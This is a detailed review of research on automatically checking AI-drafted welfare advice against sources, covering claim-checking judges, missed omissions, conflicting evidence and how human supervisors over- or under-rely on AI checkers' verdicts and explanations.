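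Liu and colleagues report that models with reasoning mode switched on score 0.92 to 0.97 at telling correct citations from incorrect ones. That score is the average of two F1 values, one for correct citations and one for incorrect ones. But the paper also gives the F1 for correct citations as 0.78 to 0.86, which means the average can't exceed 0.93. The two sets of figures conflict, so the higher one is not a safe basis for choosing a judge.

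Almost half of the errors were passages that had nothing to do with the claim, and the models recognised these easily. They were poor at identifying claims that were too broad (F1 of 0.28 to 0.53), too narrow (0.17 to 0.52) or only partly supported (0.19 to 0.43). In advice work, a typical claim that is too broad would apply a rule for private tenants to all tenants. A model that chooses the wrong type of error has still flagged the claim, so these scores do not show how many errors would be missed.

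The models' written reasoning also showed that they tended to correct a wrong name or an odd phrase silently before judging the citation. The judge can therefore hide an error, just as a splitter can by correcting the claims it copies.

Tests on legal text mostly don't measure claim checking. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four leading models marked 23 other models' answers to Brazilian examinations for judges and ranked those models almost identically, but the markers could have shared the same mistakes. *AppellateGen* (2026) compared a model's marks for AI-written appeal judgments with those of four legal experts on 50 cases. The correlation was 0.77 for outcome consistency but only 0.45 for factual consistency, which is closer to claim checking. Even there, the model graded whole judgments rather than individual claims.

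### Checking and repairing citations

The best results for current judges come from *AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks citations already attached to an answer. The study used scanned business and legal documents, including forms, letters and tables. AtomCite checks each claim against the page it cites, using both an image of the page and text extracted by software. It searches neighbouring pages only to suggest a better citation, never to decide whether the original is right.

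AtomCite judged about 93% of 928 test citations correctly, whether it used Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It accepted 5% to 6% of the bad citations and rejected 9% to 10% of the good ones. When asked directly in a single request, the same models were right 82% to 88% of the time. How a service sets up its judge can therefore matter as much as which model it buys.

These error rates would still produce many false flags in a service with good drafts. If 3% of claims were wrong, as in the earlier worked example, just under a quarter of the flagged claims would be real errors.

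The results don't transfer directly to a library of web pages. Much of AtomCite's advantage came from the page images, because the extracted text had lost details such as signatures and table layouts. Versions that used only this text were 84% to 91% accurate. Web pages already exist as clean text, so a checker would lose less by ignoring their appearance. Splitting AtomCite's claims into smaller facts lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points, which does bear on whether strong models still benefit from splitting.

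AtomCite also repairs the errors it finds. If a neighbouring page supports the claim, it changes the citation to that page, and if it finds no support, it deletes the claim. In the test set, these repairs raised the share of correct citations from 34% to between 87% and 90%.

AtomCite's repairs lost about 8% of the correct claims, and some of the new citations pointed to the wrong page. On errors that AI models had made naturally, only 51% to 59% of the corrected citations led to the right page. Qian and colleagues recommend that a person approve deletions where the stakes are high. In advice work, the corrected citation would be useful as a suggestion beside a flag, and the supervisor could accept it after checking the page.

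### When the answer key is wrong

A service needs correctly labelled test claims to choose between checkers. Qian and colleagues found that errors in the labels can make the worse checker look better. They collected 2,468 citations by AI models that an automatic method had labelled as wrong. The method compared the cited page with an incomplete list of pages known to contain the answer.

Two people then examined the citations on which any of the tested checkers had disagreed with the label. They found that 450 of the 2,468 were in fact good. They could not agree on another 109, which the researchers left out.

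| | Text-only checker | AtomCite |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors caught | 99.7–99.8% | 97.3–98.6% |
| Good citations flagged | 43.8–49.3% | 5.4–12.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 90.3–91.4% | 96.5–97.1% |

The text-only checker appeared better under the automatic labels because it rejected many good citations, and those labels wrongly counted the rejections as correct. The corrected labels reversed the ranking.

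People checked a sample of 50 of the 1,554 citations that no checker disputed and found no mistakes. This suggests an affordable way to build a test set for advice work. A service could label its past drafts automatically, run two or three checkers on them, and ask experienced advisers to judge only the disputed claims and a random sample of the rest.

### Choosing a side when sources conflict

The tests so far mostly assume that the evidence either all supports a claim or all contradicts it. In advice work, one page may give a general rule and another an exception. A judge should then report the conflict so that the supervisor can decide which passage applies.

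*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) measured how often judges pick a side when the evidence conflicts. The test used 150 AVeriTeC claims labelled as having conflicting evidence, and the judges received all of that evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence contradicted this for healthy people but included a qualification about long use of tight-fitting masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three models judged the claim false, with an average confidence of 96%.

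Xu then tested four newer models separately. The instructions let them choose "conflicting" as a verdict and explained when to use it, with three worked examples. The models still picked a side on between a fifth and almost half of the conflicting claims. When the instructions gave only a brief definition of each verdict, all four picked a side on about 60%.

Xu also made the models list the evidence on both sides before giving a verdict. The table shows the results for the conflicting claims, and how often the models wrongly reported a conflict on 100 claims with clear evidence.

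| Judge | Picked a side | Picked a side after listing both | False conflicts | False conflicts after listing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 18% | 9% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 22% | 5% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 39% | 4% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 22% | 25% | 18% | 13% |

Listing both sides helped three of the four models. However, much of GPT-5.6 Terra's gain came from calling more claims conflicting in general. It picked a side on 17 fewer claims but reported 11 more false conflicts. Only gpt-oss-120b improved without reporting more false conflicts.

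The models often listed conflicting evidence but still picked one side. GPT-5.6 Terra listed evidence for the other side in 18 of the 27 cases where it picked a side after making its list, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 23 of 33. A checker could therefore flag any claim for which the judge lists evidence on both sides, whatever the final verdict. That would catch many of these errors but also produce more false flags.

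Voting can also hide conflicts in the evidence. When an earlier panel of three models wrongly picked a side, one model had dissented in nearly half of the cases. Reporting a conflict whenever any model found one cut these errors from 18.7% to 10.0% of the claims with conflicting evidence, but it also lowered accuracy on claims with clear evidence from 78% to 67%.

All these rates depend on labels that may not be reliable. Two people independently reviewed 20 of the claims. One found three real conflicts and the other found two, with none in common. The study is better evidence that judges overlook conflicts they have written down than of exactly how often they do so.

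The same error could occur with the savings draft even if a better search gave the judge both the general limit and the exemption for money from a home sale. The judge could still apply the limit and accept the claim that a person with £17,500 cannot get Universal Credit.

### The same request, a different verdict

A checker can give different verdicts when it checks the same draft twice. Pavlíček and colleagues ran the single-search checker twice, using settings meant to make the model's replies repeatable. With the tiny collections, the judge received the same 293 requests both times but changed its verdict on 20 of them. With the full collections, it changed 32 of 292 verdicts.

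If a second check changed 7% of verdicts at random, an 18-claim draft would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one different verdict. A change between "contradicted" and "not enough information" would not affect the flags, since both verdicts produce a flag.

The cause is uncertain. Based on server logs, data stored from earlier requests might play a part, but the researchers did not test this. Results varied much less when they kept a single copy of the model loaded throughout. A charity that runs its own small judge could do the same, but one that rents a model has less control. Xu sent identical instructions and evidence to gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services, and the verdicts differed on 62 of 279 claims (22%).

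Average accuracy can hide this variation, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the first of the two repeats by Pavlíček and colleagues, 11 verdicts switched between right and wrong, yet the number of correct verdicts changed by only one in each of the three sets. A service should compare individual verdicts when it repeats a test, and should run the test again if it changes hosting company. It should also save the verdicts with each draft, so that anyone investigating a complaint can see the flags the supervisor saw.

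## Errors that claim checking does not look for

The fifth claim in the savings example, that a person with £17,500 cannot get Universal Credit, passes every step of the check. It is still bad advice for this client, because her money comes from selling her home and she wants to buy another one.

Coverage is the share of what could be wrong with an answer, omissions included, that a check examines at all. It limits what even a very accurate checker can achieve:

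share of all errors caught = coverage × share of examined errors caught

If half the errors in a service's drafts were wrong statements and half were omissions, a checker that caught 80% of the wrong statements would catch 40% of all errors. Catching every wrong statement would raise that to only 50%.

### The home-sale exception

Schedule 10 of *The Universal Credit Regulations 2013* lists money that the DWP must ignore when it adds up a claimant's savings. This includes money from the sale of a former home, if the claimant received it within the past six months and will use it to buy another home to live in. Regulation 48 of the same regulations lets the department extend the six months where that is reasonable. The 2026 edition of *ADM Chapter H2*, the DWP's guidance for decision-makers, repeats the rule and gives examples of good reasons for an extension, such as a purchase that has not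 yet completed. The claimant has to prove that the exception applies, and the money counts if there is no evidence.

The client sold her home two months ago, so for about four more months the £17,500 should not affect a claim. A good answer would explain this and tell her to declare the money and keep proof of the sale and of her plans. It would also warn her that she could lose her Universal Credit if she still has the money after six months and the department refuses an extension.

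The sale appears in neither the claim nor its best-matching passage, which is the example of Helen and her £17,000. The exception is on the same GOV.UK page, *Universal Credit*, but under an earlier heading about property. It doesn't mention the £16,000 limit or eligibility, so a search based on the claim may well rank it too low to reach the judge. The only hint of an exception next to the limit is the word "usually".

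Other sources differ in how they cover exceptions to the capital limit. The capital rules page on the website Revenuebenefits, also called *Universal Credit*, states that anyone with more than £16,000 cannot get the benefit. AskCPAG, an online service from the Child Poverty Action Group, gives the limit alongside an exception for some people moving from tax credits. That could mislead a judge even more, because it might mistake this exception for the relevant one and conclude that the client didn't qualify. The DWP's guidance for its own staff gives the general rule in one document, *Treatment of capital*, and lists the exceptions in another, *Capital disregards*. Shelter's *Universal credit capital rules*, a page for housing advisers, includes the home-sale exception, so the verdict could depend on which of these pages the search ranks first.

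### Conditions and options the draft leaves out

An omission is a condition, deadline, exception or option that the client needs to know about and the draft doesn't mention. For example, the draft leaves out the home-sale exception, so the checker has no claim about it to look up. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) examines the same problem in news previews, which can mislead readers even when they agree with the full article.

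The best test of how much harm omissions do comes from medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models, and four medical tools that write from retrieved sources, on 100 cases built from doctors' questions to specialists. For each case, three doctors rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or arranging a follow-up, by how far the benefits outweighed the harms. An answer could fail by recommending a harmful action or by leaving out a necessary one. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had a potentially severe error, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

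If severe errors in advice drafts divided between omissions and wrong statements as they did in the medical study, claim checking would cover less than 20% of them. A checker that caught 80% of the wrong statements would then catch less than 16% of the severe errors. But the medical figure for omissions may be too high for advice work. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of its task.

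*IatroBench* (2026), another medical test, scored six models separately for harm from omissions and harm from bad recommendations. All six scored worse on omissions. GPT-5.2 had the best score for bad recommendations, 0.09, but the second worst for omissions, 1.13. A model can therefore do little harm through what it recommends and still leave out a lot.

### Facts about the client that never reached the system

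If the adviser had typed only that the client has £17,500 in savings, the draft could answer the question correctly and still be wrong for the client. Checking the draft against the sources could not reveal the error, because neither contains the missing fact that decides the client's case.

Savings questions depend on several such facts. A partner's savings count too, according to the GOV.UK page, even if the partner cannot get Universal Credit. Arrears of benefits do not count for up to 12 months after the client receives them. If £2,000 of the £17,500 were recent arrears, and no other exception applied, the client would have £15,500 in savings that count. She would be under the limit, and her payment would fall by £165.30 a month. *Capital disregards* instructs DWP staff to establish where any savings above £6,000 came from.

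The medical test does not measure this gap, because Wu and colleagues added missing details to the cases before they tested the models. They did test the effect of extra details. Doctors chose ten changes to each case that should not have affected the recommendations, and every model did worse on the changed cases. An adviser who types in everything about a client may therefore get a worse draft than one who types in only the relevant facts, but the adviser may not know which facts are relevant. American trials with caseworkers offer evidence closer to advice work, because the answers to their questions about SNAP, a food benefit, depend on the client's details.

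### Guidance that is missing, outdated or for another nation

The trusted sources may lack the rule that applies to a client, contain an old version of it, or cover a different part of the country. The GOV.UK page on savings applies to England, Scotland and Wales, so an adviser in Northern Ireland needs another source. A limited set of sources, like Caddy's, is more likely to lack the rule.

Recently updated official guidance can still be partly out of date. *Capital disregards* includes a rule that took effect in July 2025, but it also says that a compensation scheme that began in March 2019 "will remain open for 2 years", and it mentions businesses resuming trade after lockdown. In DWP's manual for decision-makers, a paragraph on deposits with housing associations refers readers to paragraph H2119 for a related rule that is now in H2235.

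Two current sources can also differ. The GOV.UK page says the department will ignore money from a home sale for six months, but omits the regulations' condition that the person plans to buy another home. If a client has sold her home and intends to rent, a checker that relied on the GOV.UK page would probably accept the claim that her money does not count for six months. If the department paid her on that basis, it could later recover the overpayment.

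A service can test whether its checker accepts outdated advice by using rules it knows have changed. For example, it could submit the old rule on Section 21 evictions as a claim and see whether an outdated page leads to a verdict of "supported". It could do the same with rules that apply in only one nation. The test covers only changes the service knows about, so it can't show how many others are missing from the sources.

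### Recommendations such as "you should appeal"

Advice also contains recommendations and predictions, which are not facts a checker can look up. Tools that split answers into claims, such as Claimify, discard them. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025), a study of misleading political claims, likewise told a model that "people should do something" is not checkable because it has not happened yet.

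A suggestion about what to do can cause as much harm as a wrong figure. Suppose a draft suggests that a client give £2,000 to her sister to bring her savings below the £16,000 limit for a benefit. The limit and the arithmetic are right. But if the department decides that she gave the money away to get the benefit, it will treat her as still having the money, and she could face a penalty or prosecution. Using the money to pay off a debt would not count against her this way.

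Experts can agree on whether a recommendation is good, even though it can't be true or false. In the medical test, doctors gave each action three ratings from 1 to 9. An answer was expected to include actions rated 7 or more and avoid those rated 3 or less. For 95.5% of the actions in these two groups, the three ratings were no more than two points apart. But this method needs expert ratings for each case, and Wu and colleagues collected 12,747 for their 100 cases.

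An advice service could start with its most common recommendations and list the facts each one depends on. For "you should appeal", these include whether the client has already had a mandatory reconsideration, whether the deadline has passed, and whether appealing could leave the client with less money. A checker could look up the rules behind these questions, but the supervisor would still decide whether the recommendation is wise.

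### Comparing the draft with a list of points

Five remedies could close parts of these gaps, but the studies of omissions and completeness have measured only two of them, neither on public-sector advice.

| Remedy | Gap it addresses | Measured in these studies? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the draft with a list of points it should contain | Omissions and recommendations | Yes, on medical and general-knowledge answers |
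| Search for exceptions to supported claims | Omissions | Yes, on political and other news claims |
| Ask the client follow-up questions | Missing client facts | No, only a proposal |
| Encode eligibility rules as software | Omissions and missing client facts | No, only a proposal |
| Date every passage | Outdated guidance or guidance for another nation | No, only a proposal |

The doctors' ratings are a detailed version of the first remedy. A language model identified which of the rated actions each answer contained, and its judgments matched the doctors' about as well as the doctors' matched one another's. An advice service could write a much shorter list for each common topic. For savings, the list might include where the money came from, when the client received it and whether the client has a partner. The supervisor would see any missing point beside the draft.

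A model can also produce the list from the sources. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, measure completeness as

completeness = relevant facts in the answer ÷ all relevant facts in the sources

Dejl and colleagues compared three ways of finding the missing facts, and people checked each method's output on 50 examples based on contradictory Wikipedia passages.

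| Method | Output fully correct |
|---|---|
| Split the answer and the sources into claims and compare them | 48% |
| Turn the texts into questions and compare the answers each text gives | 66% |
| Give one model the question, the sources and the answer, and ask what is missing | 88% |

Splitting text into claims, the basis of claim checking, was the worst way to find omissions. The researchers think this is because the model compared claims without their context. The method also needs many comparisons: 1,960 if a draft contains five claims and the sources contain 40 relevant ones. Asking one model directly takes much less computation, but its results depended more on the choice of model. In long texts, asking directly sometimes failed to recognise the same fact in different words.

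Dejl and colleagues then had five models answer 500 questions from a Reddit forum, using three web texts for each question, and told them to be comprehensive. The most complete model included 71% of the relevant facts when measured by the question method and 83% by the direct method, so a service can't compare scores from different methods.

The formula also counts every fact equally, so the home-sale exception would have the same weight as the fact that Premium Bonds count as savings. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that a list of yes-or-no points also cannot show when any one of several facts is enough, or when order matters. For example, an answer that tells a client to appeal and then ask for a mandatory reconsideration has both steps but in the wrong order. The paper proposes lists that record importance, alternatives and order, but warns that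 automatic judges cannot apply them reliably.

A list made from the sources also can't include anything missing from them. If the sources contain an outdated rule, the draft may even lose marks for leaving that rule out.

The simplest version of this remedy is to tell the drafting model to be complete. In the medical test, this improved the general models but worsened the tools that write from retrieved sources, probably because their developers had already given them carefully written instructions. A service that uses retrieval should test such an instruction before adopting it. Giving people the missing points may not be enough either. In a randomised study of an AI assistant with 101 doctors, the doctors often left its appropriate suggestions out of their own plans.

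### Searching for exceptions to supported claims

Most checkers stop once they find support for a claim. *eTracer* (2026) also looks for sentences in the sources that contradict it. That would help with conflicting pages, but the home-sale passage does not contradict the general limit and matters only because this client's money came from a home sale.

Tang, Wang and Tung designed a system called TRACER for half-truths, which are claims that are accurate but mislead because they omit something important. Applied to the savings example, it would work as follows:

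1. It sorts the evidence into what the claim presents and what it leaves out. The home-sale rule belongs to the second group.
2. It infers the message that a reader will take from the claim, here that the client cannot get Universal Credit.
3. It lists what must be true for that message to hold, such as that all £17,500 counts as savings.
4. It asks whether the message would survive if that assumption were false. It would not, so the system looks for evidence on the assumption and reconsiders the verdict.

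A test of TRACER used 2,000 political claims rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, including 406 half-truths. A checker that splits claims found 37.9% of the half-truths alone and 66.8% with TRACER, but about 45% of its "half-true" verdicts were still wrong. A checker that reasoned step by step without splitting found 63.8% alone and 79.3% with TRACER, but it used a different language model, so splitting may not explain the difference.

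The test was easier than advice work in one respect, because the evidence came from PolitiFact's own articles, in which journalists had already collected the missing context. *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that has to search for that context. One model uses the retrieved passages to argue for the claim, another looks for what is missing, and a third decides after up to three rounds of debate.

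| Test | F1 for half-truths |
|---|---|
| PolitiFact claims, all the evidence provided | 61.1 |
| PolitiFact claims, 20 retrieved passages | 56.5 |
| The same 20 passages, without the debate | 41.5 |
| AVeriTeC claims | 23.8 |

The debate helped a lot when the evidence came from a search. With all the evidence provided, it recognised half-truths no better than a checker with TRACER, which scored 61.5. The low AVeriTeC score suggests that the method may not work as well on other material, although AVeriTeC gives half-truths and conflicting evidence the same label. These results came from GPT-4o-mini, and current models would probably do better.

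In advice work, a search for exceptions would often find too many. The GOV.UK page on savings lists more than a dozen compensation schemes whose payments do not count, as well as rules on personal injury, bereavement and home repairs. If a checker showed all of these for every client with more than £16,000, the relevant one would be hard to find. The checker needs the client's facts to select it.

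### Follow-up questions and rules as software

The system could instead turn likely exceptions into questions, such as "Did any of the money come from selling a home in the past six months?" The adviser could ask the client these before the supervisor sees the draft. For common topics, a fixed rule may be enough. For example, the adviser could always ask where the money came from when a client has savings above £6,000, following the DWP's practice. But each question takes time, and the client may already have left.

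The studies by Tang, Wu, Dejl and their colleagues did not test how well AI systems ask follow-up questions. A service could test this by removing one decisive fact from each of several past cases and counting how often the system asks for it. It should also count unnecessary questions, since a system that asked about everything would always ask for the missing fact.

Eligibility rules written as software can make some questions unavoidable. For a single person's savings, the core of the program would be

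savings that count = total savings − amounts the rules exclude

The program would then apply the two savings limits and the £4.35 reductions to the result. In the example, it would exclude the whole £17,500 and find that savings do not reduce the payment. It could also give the date the six months end. It can't finish the calculation until somebody enters the excluded amounts, whereas a language model can write a fluent answer without them.

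Software can count six months, but a person still has to judge whether an extension is "reasonable" or whether the client really intends to live in the new home. The program can also leave out rules. If a programmer started from Helen's example and missed the home-sale rule, every answer on the topic would contain the same mistake. Experts would have to check the program against the regulations and update it when the regulations change.

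### Dating every passage

A date on each passage could help the supervisor spot old guidance. A date for the whole page is not enough. GOV.UK last updated its savings page on 22 July 2025, but only to add a compensation scheme to a list, so the date doesn't show that anyone rechecked the paragraph on home sales. Each passage would need the date someone last confirmed it, the period when its rule applies, and the nations it covers. The checker could then reject a passage about England as evidence for a client in Scotland.

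Age alone is a poor sign of error, since much of the law on savings dates from 2013 and still applies. A more useful system would link each passage to the law behind it and mark the passage for review when that law changes. DWP's manual cites the regulation below most of its rules, so software could build many of these links automatically. It could also check the manual's internal references, and would probably have caught the one to paragraph H2119.

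## Experiments on people who check AI answers with help

A checker reduces errors only if the person reading its output responds well. People can over-rely on AI output by accepting it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting it when it is right. Supervisors already risk both when they read a draft answer, and a checker adds a second AI output that they can misjudge. They may pass a false claim because the checker didn't flag it, or delete a correct claim because it did.

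Researchers have tested such responses in controlled experiments, but none in advice work. Participants judged statements about subjects such as general knowledge, wildlife research, online shopping and maths. Most were members of the public recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and none were advice supervisors. Supervisors know the rules and are responsible for the result, so the effects could be much larger or smaller in an advice service. The differences between kinds of help are probably a better guide than the exact figures.

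The main concern is that people are more likely to accept a false claim when a language model argues for it. It dates from a 2023 experiment in which Si and colleagues compared a search engine with a model's explanations as help for people checking claims. According to Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), who later ran a related experiment, the explanations in the 2023 experiment made checking efficient but had this effect.

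### Google DeepMind's checker and its human raters

The closest test of claim checking with people comes from Google DeepMind. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025; since revised) used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

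Their checker is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web for evidence on each, selects word-for-word quotes, explains what they imply and rates each claim. A sentence counts as accurate only if all its claims do. A checker for advice drafts would work in much the same way, except that it would search a fixed set of trusted sources instead of the open web.

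The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted runs, which left about 33. The most common rating became the AI's verdict, and its confidence was

confidence = runs that agree with the verdict ÷ all usable runs

For example, if 33 runs split 20 to 13, the confidence is 61%. This is more informative than asking a model how sure it is if the runs disagree more often on sentences the AI gets wrong, as they did in this test.

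The AI's verdict was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while people who researched them online without AI help were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had five or six human ratings on average, and taking the majority rating raised human accuracy to 80.6%, although the paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the same measure.

### Sending only the uncertain items to people

The AI lost its advantage over the human majority when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. The researchers therefore tried using the human verdict on these 280 sentences and the AI's verdict on the other 1,638, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. They chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

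Routing also leaves most of the material unread by people. The reported figures imply that the AI was right on about 92% of the sentences it kept, so roughly 125 errors, slightly more than half of all those it made, passed without anyone seeing them. An advice service that let confident drafts skip the supervisor would accept errors of this kind, and the accreditation for immigration advice would not allow it.

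Routing works only if people are right on some items that the AI gets wrong and the confidence score shows which items those are. Rishub Jain, who led the DeepMind study, also led two later projects that tested this on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 questions from nine datasets, covering subjects such as science, factual search, long documents and deception. A follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), used 3,957 questions and 416 people.

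| Study | People (majority) | AI | Result of routing | Perfect choice between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% | Not given |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | About 78% |
| Shi and colleagues | 62.5% | 65.3% | On average, 0.3 points below the better of the two | 78.0% |

The gain of 0.4 points in the nine-dataset study is too small to distinguish from no gain. The researchers left one dataset out of the routing test because the AI, GPT-5-mini, had already answered 98.3% of it correctly. On the remaining questions, people were right and the AI wrong only 8.9% of the time, which limited the gain possible from any routing. The AI's confidence was also about as high on its wrong answers as on its right ones.

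Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which people and AI were closer in ability, and there was more to gain from choosing between their answers. On 12.7% of all questions, people were right and Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was wrong. But the researchers could not identify those questions with their routing rules. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination, picked in hindsight, routing did slightly worse on average than always using either the human or the AI, whichever was more accurate overall.

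One finding from the follow-up supports keeping a person in the process. Human errors correlated with AI errors at 0.41, while Sonnet's errors correlated with those of Google's Gemini at 0.60, so a human reader's judgement was more independent than that of a second company's model. This fits what Gorbett and colleagues found about models from different families.

The three studies suggest that routing is useful for some factual checking but too unreliable to decide which drafts go unread. An advice service could use it more cautiously by sending every draft to a supervisor and using the confidence score to decide which drafts get the most time.

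### Ten versions of the same task

Jain and colleagues also tested what to show people once a sentence reaches them. They set up ten versions of the task, one without help and nine that showed different parts of the checker's output. A different group of about 72 people worked on each version. Everyone who received help also read warnings that it could mislead them.

The table shows five of the versions, with the average accuracy of individual people on the 280 uncertain sentences.

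| What people saw | All sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two complete cases, one for each verdict | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

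The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. It shows why the fullest help was not the best. Reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right but lowered it by about 16 when the AI was wrong, so people were only slightly more accurate than without help. Only selected quotes clearly improved overall accuracy.

A verdict can be wrong even when the quotes behind it are sound. Pavlíček and colleagues' checker, for example, had the complete evidence for 56 of the claims it got wrong. A person who sees the passage without the verdict still has a chance to read it correctly, which may be why quotes did no harm on the sentences that the AI misjudged.

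The versions between these extremes fit the same pattern, though less clearly. A verdict with a confidence score led to over-reliance even without reasoning. People who saw a verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, were also less accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong, but those differences could have been due to chance. Presenting a case for each side avoided over-reliance, mainly because it didn't help people at all. It also gave them twice as much text as any other version, and many may have ignored it.

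In a further test, people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Those without help became more accurate on the sentences that the AI got wrong, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. A supervisor's sense of responsibility may be a stronger motive than a bonus, but this result is a reason not to depend on it.

Every form of help also slowed people down, and search results took the most time. That would be a real drawback in a four-minute cycle.

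The 280 sentences were those where the AI was least reliable. Some other kinds of help worked better than quotes on sentences where the AI was more confident. A supervisor who sees every draft would mostly read claims that the checker judges correctly, so verdicts might do less harm overall than they did here, but the harm would still fall on the claims where the supervisor's judgement matters most.

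### Practice and the loss of the benefit

The study's best result, 91.3%, comes from combining the AI's confident verdicts with those of people who saw search results and quotes. The researchers opened this round to everyone who had taken part before, and 264 people joined. Their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences.

The comparison with 89.3% makes the quotes look too helpful, because that figure came from people who were new to the study. As Jain and colleagues acknowledge, part of the two-point gain may come from practice. A later round, with about 470 people in each group, better separates the effect of the quotes from that of practice. By then, people working without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Combining their majority verdicts with the AI's gave 90.3% accuracy, and adding quotes raised this only to 90.5%.

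Fuller help had begun to lower individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences, which was 74.1% without help but 70.0% with the reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. The researchers attribute this change over time to experience, although it may also partly reflect who chose to come back.

Supervisors are probably more like the experienced group than the newcomers, since they check answers every day and know the subject. Quotes might therefore add little to their accuracy, and a persuasive wrong verdict could lead them to set aside what they already know. A one-afternoon trial might not show this, and its results could favour a display that stops helping within weeks.

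### Explanations that defend the answer

Quotes could still be worthwhile if they saved time. In the DeepMind study, participants without help did their own research, but an advice supervisor usually starts from links to known pages. The experiment by Irons and colleagues at CSIRO, the Australian research agency, is closer to the supervisor's situation because everyone worked from a known article.

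The participants were 162 Americans recruited online. They checked 15 answers that an AI system had extracted from three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it recommended. The researchers had replaced an average of 30% of the answers with plausible false ones. One group of 54 could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked highest for the answer. The third saw an AI explanation and could not open the article.

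| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | About 74% | About 81% | About 40% |
| Correct answers accepted | About 91% | About 84% | About 98% |

The last two rows follow from the rows above them. With 30% of answers wrong,

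share of wrong answers accepted = (share accepted − share judged rightly + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

For the explanation group, this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 60%, so they caught about 40%.

The three groups' overall accuracy did not differ by more than chance could explain, but the explanation group was clearly worse at catching errors. Overall accuracy obscures this difference because most answers were correct, so someone who accepts almost everything still scores well. It would obscure the difference even more in advice drafts with an error rate far below 30%.

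The explanations were biased by design. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate". It sometimes explained why a false answer was false instead, and they kept those explanations. But they had told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, so people expected an independent check and often read a defence. The result is a strong reason not to let a drafting model explain its own answers. It is less informative about a checker that looks for errors, except when that checker has made the same mistake as the drafting model and argues for it.

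People who saw the explanations placed more trust in the AI that had written the answers, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those given the full article and 4.3 among those given the paragraphs. They did not trust the explanations themselves more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs. A supervisor who reads many well-argued explanations might come to read the drafts less critically.

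People given three paragraphs took over a quarter less time than people given the full article, and caught errors at least as well. But they under-relied on the AI, rejecting about one correct answer in six. The researchers suspect this happened when the paragraphs didn't contain enough information to judge the answer. Paragraphs worked as well as the article for short facts such as a location. For lists and summaries, people with the article were somewhat more accurate, though the difference was not statistically clear. Benefit rules with exceptions are more like those longer answers, so a passage beside a claim should link to its place on the full page.

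### Highlights, rankings and red flags

A claim-by-claim display relies mainly on marking text, and the marks themselves can mislead. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) coloured phrases in AI answers to match the facts in the question they came from. They asked 63 students to judge answers to maths and reading questions, with two minutes for each.

The colours cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds. With them, students recognised more of the correct answers (84.5%, compared with 78.8% without colours) but caught fewer of the wrong ones (54.8%, compared with 72.2%). The colours showed only where a fact came from, yet students seem to have read them as a sign that the answer was right.

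If 3% of answers were wrong, as in the earlier worked example, the colours would raise the overall share of correct judgements from about 79% to 84%, even though people would catch fewer errors. A service that measured only overall accuracy would adopt them. The finding is also a reason not to mark supported claims in green, since a supervisor could easily take the colour as approval of the advice when it shows only that the claim matches a page.

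Marking only the doubtful parts avoids that signal. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that highlights these parts, ranks them and explains what might be wrong with each. The display estimates doubt mainly from signals inside the model that wrote the text, without checking a source. The comparison display used the same scoring method to label every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 prepared AI-written texts for a teammate and could check only five items in each text.

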